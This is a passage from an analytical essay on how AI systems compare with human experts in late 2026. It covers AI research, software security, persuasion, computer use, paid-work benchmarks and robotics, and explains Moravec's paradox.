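Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores. For the side with the higher final score, $C(s)$ is the number of chip hours it needed to reach $s$. For the other side, $C(s)$ is the whole budget. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches the same score after 20, then $m=2$.

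Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including salary. The model refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changes the result. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval that starts at 0.76, so it may be no better than the experts.

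In one respect, the comparison is unusually unfavorable to the models. Each model was scored on its average over six attempts at a problem, while the humans were scored on their best attempt. The ARC-AGI result favored the model instead, because o3 had 1,024 attempts at every puzzle.

In other respects the test favours the models. Every problem came with a quick and accurate way to score progress, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems and retested two older models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems. The experts always had the scoring method, and they might also have done worse without it.

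The experts were also better at telling real improvements from noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest of the experts first checked how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

The models may only be good at recombining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the published literature. They found none among the experts' submissions either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe, and 8% changed a known component. So the lack of invention doesn't count against the claim that Opus 5.5 beat these experts, although it suggests that we can learn little from the test about the rare ideas that change a field.

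TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. The closest evidence on that comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, who showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked how often the models preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Since guessing would give 50%, the model's rescaled score, with 0 for chance and 1 for the human level, is

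$$\frac{60-50}{77-50}\approx 0.37.$$

That is a poor result, but *TASTE* could not have shown superhuman judgement. A model with better judgement than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them, and the test would count each disagreement as an error.

### Software security

AI systems now find software flaws on a very large scale. Genewein and colleagues report nearly one thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that its maintainers had missed, even though Linux is among the most closely studied software in the world.

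GPT-6 Astra can also turn flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests this with known flaws, it scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model. Because training data might have described older flaws, OpenAI built a second version with 20 serious flaws from the preceding three months. Astra scored 39% on this version, though some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. During the test, it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

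OpenAI's scores compare models with each other, not with security experts, so they can't show whether Astra outperforms people. Better evidence comes from expert assessors, who found that Astra, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in browsers that had extra protection against attack. Few human specialists can do that, so Astra ranks with the best people in the field. It can probably also do more of this work than they can, because it is fast and many copies can run at once.

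### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is older, and the comparison group is weaker. In a trial published by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in 2025, 900 Americans held short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

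In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people a bonus for persuading others to choose a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one, in an online quiz. The human persuaders succeeded about 60% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68%.

Both trials tested models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well have a larger lead. But the human persuaders were members of the public writing to strangers, so the trials support only the claim that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people in short written conversations. That is well below the standard AI has met in mathematics. The trials don't show that AI is more persuasive than an experienced negotiator or fraudster, who can also use a face, a voice and a relationship built over months.

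### Using a computer and learning new games

In early 2026, leading AI models could already use more languages than any person, but they could not beat children at Pokémon. Todd listed several things that AI did worse than almost any adult at the time, including simple web navigation, any job that takes more than a couple of days, and running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it.

At least the first of these weaknesses has shrunk. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model carries out tasks by operating a computer through its screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The model it replaced scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%, though failures are still common.

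ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player can learn an unfamiliar game without instructions by comparing the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and OpenAI gives the model's overall score as 99.9%. But *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports a much lower score for the same model in the standard set-up used for every company's models.

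OpenAI says its own set-up changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that neither change is specific to this test. That seems a fair way to measure what the model can do for a customer, but it is a less fair comparison with other models. It also means that whether Astra is superhuman at these games depends on the software around it.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody has prepared for testing. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company instead looked at its own researchers' work and estimated how often AI agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

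| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, which means watching a model's progress and noticing problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code has to be correct and fast, and it has to fit into a large existing system, which may be why agents fail at it more often.

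These percentages are completion rates, and OpenAI did not compare them with a human rate. A capable researcher would presumably finish most tasks that should take an afternoon, so an agent that finishes 46% of them is less reliable than the people who use it. It may still be useful because it can try many tasks at once, but it can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, and that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

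The result seems to conflict with TasteVal, in which a model beat experts at AI research. Much of the difference probably comes from how the tasks were set up. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a clear goal and a reliable score, whereas an agent inside a company has to work out what a colleague wants and deal with existing code. The gap is also closing fast, since the success rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities AI research needs are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

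### Paid work

Two benchmarks test AI on work that people are paid to do, and their results are very different. OpenAI's GDPval covers the highest-earning, mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses freelance projects that clients commissioned. Epoch AI describes how GDPval works, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains the Remote Labor Index.

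| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio, web apps |
| Human comparison | A professional's work on the same task | The work of the freelancer who did the job |
| Judges | Experts who don't know which work is the model's | People who decide whether a client would accept the model's work |
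| Success | The model's work wins or ties | The model's work is at least as good |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Highest score found | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

GPT-5.5 appears in both columns, and it matched or beat a professional on more than four fifths of the tasks in one set and about one sixteenth in the other. The scoring rules can't explain much of this gap, because both count a tie as a success. The length of the work doesn't seem to be the cause either. The median Remote Labor Index project took a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, but models did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones.

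The products themselves are a more likely explanation. A language model can write a report directly, but to make an animation or a 3D model of a piece of jewellery, it has to operate design software, look at the result and notice what is wrong with it. In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 produced a much better 3D model than earlier systems had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a rough, untextured shape.

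The Center for AI Safety gave the models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics chip. A second AI agent criticized the work so the first could revise it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have cut many projects short. The median freelancer earned $200. A lack of time or money is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

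Human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. A judge has to open the files and inspect them in the right software, which AI systems do poorly. This is a reason to be suspicious of any high score on complex work that comes only from an AI judge.

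GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% on GDPval is strong evidence that it can match ordinary professional work on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it is superhuman at them. The score counts ties as successes, so a model whose work was always exactly as good as the professional's would score 100% without outperforming anyone. The comparison is also with an experienced professional in each occupation, not the best in the world.

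Even a perfect score on both tests would leave part of each job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An accountant also has to find out what the client needs, chase missing documents and remember what went wrong last year.

### Why the lead is so uneven

Software tends to be furthest ahead where success is easy to check. A computer can verify a proof, test whether an attack works and count the moves in a game, so developers can let a model practise millions of times and reward it for each success. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, based on interviews by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts hard-to-verify tasks first among the barriers to automating most mental work. For example, the merits of a business strategy may take years to show, and people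 may never agree on whether an advertisement is good.

Such lists go out of date quickly. Most of the experts interviewed saw a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming of AI, but the new bounds on prime gaps are hard to reconcile with that, at least in mathematics. Other concerns, including reliability, learning on the job and coping with messy surroundings, have held up better and fit the failures in OpenAI's research tasks and the freelance projects quite well.

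People also tend to misjudge which tasks will be hard for a machine. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that leading models reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Similarly, in the Remote Labor Index, models could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

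*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's performance on work tasks improves broadly and gradually, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. The finding is based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks. It is compatible with AI being much better at some online tasks than others. All the tasks studied involve text and were ones that a language model could attempt, so AI can improve steadily on written work and still be far behind on animation. Steady improvement also doesn't mean that AI started at the same level on every task.

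A weakness in one model can also largely disappear in the next. On a test of reading printed sheet music for string quartets, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Any list of online tasks that AI can't do therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

### Many, most or all?

Calling a system "superhuman at online tasks" could mean that it beats the best experts at many of them, most of them or all of them. The evidence for late 2026 supports "many". Mathematics is the clearest case. AI is probably also superhuman at finding and exploiting software flaws and at designing small AI experiments, though the evidence on experiment design covers only eight problems and has a wide margin of error. It has been superhuman for years at recalling facts and working across dozens of languages.

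Software does not outperform people at every online task. Fable 5 fell short of the freelancer on about 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and these freelancers were working professionals rather than the best in their fields.

"Most" is the difficult case, because it depends on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose, very crudely, that all online work resembled either GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, and let $w$ be the share that resembles GDPval. GPT-5.5 would then match or beat a professional on a share of

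$$0.849\,w+0.063\,(1-w)$$

of the work, which passes one half when $w$ is above about 0.56. Someone who thinks mainly of offices full of reports and spreadsheets could reasonably put $w$ higher than that, and someone who thinks of design studios could put it lower. So a fair-minded person could already believe that AI *matches professionals* at most online tasks.

Being superhuman at most online tasks is a stronger claim, because AI would have to beat the best experts, and ties would not count. No test of paid work comes close to showing this. Newer models would surely do better than these figures, since the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. But that score would have to more than triple before AI even matched the freelancers on half of the projects.

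## How good are machines at physical tasks in late 2026?

Robots are still worse than an ordinary adult at most physical tasks, especially handling objects. They are improving quickly, and on some tests general-purpose language models now control robots better than software built for the purpose. A few specialized machines can beat the best humans at a single physical task, such as drone racing.

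### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) chose 14 tasks, looked for the best robot at each, and graded how close it was to regular use. They counted only robots that sense their surroundings and decide what to do without a human operator. This excludes most industrial robots, such as an arm that welds the same joint on every car.

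| Grade | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
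| Pilot deployment | Real use in a few places | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks reached one of the top two grades. Wheeled robots were delivering meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan, self-driving wheelchairs were carrying passengers at Narita Airport, and underwater drones were inspecting pipes. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking reached either grade. Navigation requires less precision, because a robot that is 10 centimetres off target can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass.

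Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, moves items in and out of storage about as fast as a person, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. Rivière and Denain concluded from interviews with roboticists that warehouse systems like this succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon makes the job easier by keeping people out of Vulcan's work area, and the robot calls for human help when it can't handle an item.

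By contrast, robots are far from passing the furniture assembly test. To pass, a robot would have to build something like an IKEA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person takes, without having trained on that particular piece. In the closest attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to help the robot grip it.

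Laundry falls between the two, and results depend heavily on the items being folded. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A company that washes hotel towels could use DYNA's robot today, but a family would probably find Physical Intelligence's robot frustrating.

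Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain don't see this as the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But that is only 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so a robot that takes five times as long as a worker still does only half as much work in a day. Slowness matters less at home, where a robot can fold laundry while everyone is out.

The bigger problem was transfer, which means handling objects and places that were not part of the robot's training. Physical Intelligence had a robot that could unlock a door with a key, but didn't show it opening any other door. Laundry and tidying were exceptions. One of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in. Poor transfer is acceptable in a factory, where the owner can keep everything the same, but a household robot has to handle new objects, such as a pan someone has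 just bought.

A successful demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, and expected them to take robots years. Robots completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded, on average, in 52% of their attempts at the challenges the company took on. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put robots' failure rate on household tasks at about 88%, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026).

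### Language models begin to control robots

In July 2026, language models were still poor at controlling robots directly. Anthropic found that even when a language model supervised a vision-language-action model, the pair usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 got a robot dog working quickly but struggled to make it move a beach ball precisely.

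OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and users soon found that it could specify exactly where a robot's gripper should go. Williams lists demonstrations in which Astra sliced cucumbers, drove a car in a parking lot and solved a Rubik's Cube in simulation. OpenAI had announced Astra as a model for work on computers, so its skill with robots surprised many roboticists.

Repeated trials were less impressive than the videos. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts with a real robot arm, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle piece has to be placed almost exactly, while a bowl will catch a block that lands a few centimetres off. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and kept the robot going for only five seconds.

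Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is a problem even for slow tasks. "Currently it's not very useful," Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Williams, but added that the model had shocked people. Another objection is that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot using it would be helpless if its internet connection failed.

A result from November weakens the objection about size. Song Han's group at MIT used only simulation to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, to control robots. 凤凰网's *逼近GPT-6 Astra！韩松团队让Qwen3.8-27B在5090上操作机械臂，现已开源* (2026) reports that the trained model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used, compared with none of 30 before the training. A 60% success rate is too low for most jobs, but the model is small enough to run locally, so it can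 keep working when the internet connection fails.

### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports Astra's results from 50 attempts at each simulated task and compares them with those of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard in September, the best of which was DM0.5. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in each of the leaderboard's five categories.

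| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon (many steps) | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra had the highest average, but DM0.5, which came second, beat it in three of the five categories. DM0.5 is therefore the better choice for fitting parts together. Astra failed more than three quarters of the time, though it did far better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April and which succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts.

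Astra does much better when it has more chances to correct its mistakes. In tests reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra first studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote notes and code for itself. With this preparation and up to ten times the usual number of steps, it succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo attempts, roughly three times its rate under the standard limit. The extra steps continued the same attempt, so if Astra knocked something over, it had to notice and carry on from there. The higher score therefore reflects an ability to recover from errors.

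The score is still better evidence about simulated robots than real ones. The same team tried Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including a humanoid and a wheeled robot with an arm, and found it harder to improve success by using extra steps. Real motors have mechanical limits, a clumsy movement can be dangerous, and some mistakes are permanent. Recordings of successful attempts were also expensive or impossible to get. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

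Astra also had difficulty telling whether it had succeeded. In the team's more realistic simulation, where time kept passing while the model was thinking, Astra could lose track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. The scene sometimes changed before it had decided what to do. The team concludes that Astra has "largely crossed the threshold of embodied competence" but is not yet practical.

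Other tests found a similar pattern. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra led the comparisons of short-range navigation, but in several studies of object handling it did better when combined with a specialized policy. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models easily beat specialized policies at following instructions and understanding space in a simulated contest. All four did worse than a specialized policy called Paimon at more complex handling, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

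In one failure in that contest, the model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it properly. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The robot was physically capable of the task, but the model lacked knowledge that most children have.

### Ten tasks for a humanoid

Artificial Analysis tested models with real robot arms in its laboratory in October. In November it followed with AA-Robotics-Sim, the simulated test that includes the dishwasher. In this test, models control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf, fitting a part onto a cart and watering plants.

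A model first gets five practice episodes at a task, each in a different scene. It can keep only what it writes down, such as notes and code. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each with a copy of the same files. The test measures how well a model can learn from a little practice and apply that learning in new scenes, the kind of transfer that Rivière and Denain rarely found in February.

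GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Artificial Analysis reports that every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode.

Forty of Astra's 61 successes came from navigation and the piano, abacus and cart tasks, and it was perfect on the last three. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and fewer than 6% of their dishwasher attempts ended with the dish in the rack.

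Pressing a piano key requires accurate aim but no grip, while loading a dishwasher requires the robot to keep hold of a plate as it turns, bends and finds a narrow slot. The results are consistent with the failures on real robot arms, where Astra could drop a block into a bowl but rarely fit a puzzle piece. They also show that calling Astra 61% as good as a person would be misleading, because almost any adult could load the dishwasher every time, but many would need some practice to play an unfamiliar tune without a mistake.

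### What does it mean for robot skill to double?

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 23, 2026) makes the most dramatic claim about recent progress. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating for each policy. The top policy's odds of outscoring an older policy called π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

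The ratings work like those in chess. If policy A has rating $R_A$ and policy B has rating $R_B$, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

$$10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}.$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051 and π0 about 1250, a lead of roughly 800 points, so the odds are about 100 to 1 in Astra's favor. Ratings like these are popular in robotics because testing every policy on everything would be very expensive. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that they show roughly how competitive a model is with the alternatives.

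But the odds measure how often a robot outscores π0, not how often it completes a task. Suppose one robot completes 10% of the tasks on every benchmark and another completes 5%. The first will outscore the second almost every time, so its odds against the second will be very high, even though it fails 90% of the tasks. The odds can also keep doubling while the chance of outscoring π0 barely rises. Odds of 100 to 1 already mean a chance of about 99%. Another year of doubling every five weeks would raise the odds to well over 100,000 to 1, but the chance could rise by at most about one percentage point.

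Playground's figures for completed tasks are easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in three months. This is strong evidence that progress sped up in the autumn. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, however, the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

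Most of that time and money goes on failed attempts. If an attempt takes $t$ minutes and succeeds with probability $p$, the average time per success is $t/p$. With $p=0.1$ and an average of 30 minutes per success, each attempt takes about three minutes and, by the same reasoning, costs about $11.50. Playground projects that within a year the top model could complete nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. The saving would come entirely from fewer failures.

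That projection assumes that the pace since September continues, but it could easily change because it depends heavily on two models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points to the top rating in eight days. By the formula above, that multiplied the odds by about five, out of a total rise of a little over ninefold in three months. Policies designed only for robots have stayed on the slower two-year trend. If the top model did the same, Playground's estimate is that it would complete about a quarter of the hardest tasks in a year.

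Playground also offers to evaluate developers' robot models, so it benefits from interest in robot benchmarks. The one-in-ten figure therefore deserves as much attention as the five-week doubling in the headline, though this incentive is no reason to doubt Playground's measurements.

### Machines that beat people physically

Machines have long been stronger and faster than people in simple ways. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, and an industrial robot can weld a car body to within a fraction of a millimetre. Machines that beat people at tasks requiring closed-loop control are more interesting, because they have to react to what is happening around them. Each does only one job. They have the opposite strengths to a language model that can prove theorems but can't load a dishwasher.

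The clearest case is drone racing, in which pilots steer drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a drone that learned to race mostly in simulation and flew using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. It raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races.

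The human pilots were about as strong a comparison group as possible, but Swift's number of wins is weaker evidence than it looks. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still do at least this well about one time in five. Its speed is better evidence. Swift flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second, and eight of its ten losses came from collisions rather than slow flying. It also had some advantages, since it reacted faster than a person can and its sensors measured motion that the pilots couldn't feel. It had learned only that track, and a change in the lighting could have made it fail.

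In April 2025, a drone from a Delft University of Technology team went further by winning a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including former champions of a professional league. The course was outside the team's own laboratory. By then, it was reasonable to call the best racing drones superhuman at flying a known course. Neither race tested other drone tasks, such as searching a collapsed building.

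*The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. The winning time at the same event a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. Tiangong Ultra was superhuman at covering the distance, but it could not stop, which even a small child can do, and it crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Asséo helps to sell robots in Europe, but the time and the crash are matters of fact.

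How good a robot seems at table tennis depends on its opponents. A robot that Google DeepMind presented in 2024 played 29 people it had never faced. It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against advanced ones. Overall it won 13 of the 29 matches, so it was better than most people who have never had a lesson but far from superhuman. Newer robots may well be stronger.

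Driverless cars matter most in practice. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles on public roads with those of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The 85% figure is less certain than it sounds because serious crashes are rare.

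The comparison group in that study was everyone who drives in those cities, including people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Some of the difference could also come from Waymo's newer vehicles. The insurer Swiss Re checked this in an earlier study with Waymo, using claims from 25.3 million miles. The age of the car explained very little, since Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

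Neither study compared Waymo with the safest human drivers, such as sober professionals with decades of experience, who might do much better than the average. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff can advise the software in confusing situations. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the roads they serve, but nobody has yet shown that they are safer than the best drivers.

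## Why has physical skill lagged, and can digital skill make up the difference?

Physical skill has lagged largely because software can practise many online tasks millions of times, cheaply and with instant feedback, while a robot has to learn from slow, expensive attempts with real objects. Better software can remove much of this disadvantage. But it can't by itself give a robot better hands, a sense of touch or parts that don't wear out.

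### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed the gap long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, which could already prove theorems in logic and geometry. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. By 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if a person typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

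Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are often hard to automate. Like Brooks, Moravec attributed this to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still fairly bad at it. We rarely notice how difficult it is to pick up a cup, because almost everyone can do it.

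The age of a skill can't be the whole explanation. Animals have been communicating for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. He also explains that physical tasks look easy because people judge difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. The best mathematicians are far ahead of the average person, but almost any adult can button a shirt. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate mathematical reasoning and programming before plumbing or car repair, and two years later that looks right.

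The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, where he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers seldom discuss these, and the tasks that remain are bound to be easy for one side and hard for the other. Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Recognizing objects in pictures was a standard example of something computers couldn't do, but they suddenly became much better at it around 2012.

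Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to forecast which tasks AI will master next, but the present gap remains. The evolutionary explanation doesn't identify what engineers need to fix, so it helps to look at practical obstacles, such as those the technology writer Steve Newman (2026) lists in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

Some of Newman's obstacles are problems of understanding, such as picking out an object in a cluttered room, planning the steps of a job and knowing where a household keeps its supplies. General-purpose models have already become much better at these. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of object-handling tasks in which the model wrote down the aim of each movement. The model failed most often at grasping, and only 0.2% of its failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. That figure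 is a little low because a movement counted as a wrong choice only if it contradicted the model's stated aim, so a bad plan carried out faithfully would not have counted.

### Too little practice

Language models learn from a large share of the books ever written and much of the web. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody has a comparable record of human movement. To train RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Lee reports that workers then spent 17 months operating the robots remotely to record about 130,000 demonstrations. That is only about 20 per robot per day.

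The recordings also leave out a lot. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on what such demonstrations usually lack. The operators can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists or what its fingers are touching. They can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and their movements are accurate only to within about 1 to 3 centimetres. This is good enough for folding towels, but a robot that copies these demonstrations is unlikely to become good at threading a needle. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, have turned to videos of people doing chores, which are easier to collect but don't record forces, such as how hard someone squeezes a sponge.

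Better software could make up for much of the missing data. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems learn from much more data than a human brain does, so the brain must have better ways of learning at least some skills. If developers found similar methods, robots could learn more from existing demonstrations.

Text can also provide part of what a robot needs. *VIA* (2026) describes a system that lets ordinary coding agents control robots. When the agents received a plain-text example listing positions for the robot to pass through, the success rate on simulated tasks rose from 62% to 76% for Anthropic's Claude Code and from 68% to 74% for OpenAI's Codex.

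Robots also lack the quick, automatic checks that help software improve at online tasks. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics to Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A robot's success is also easy to judge, but a person has to do it. For *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, a paper on one of Google's earlier projects, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) had three people watch a video of each attempt by the robot and counted it as a success if two of them agreed that it was.

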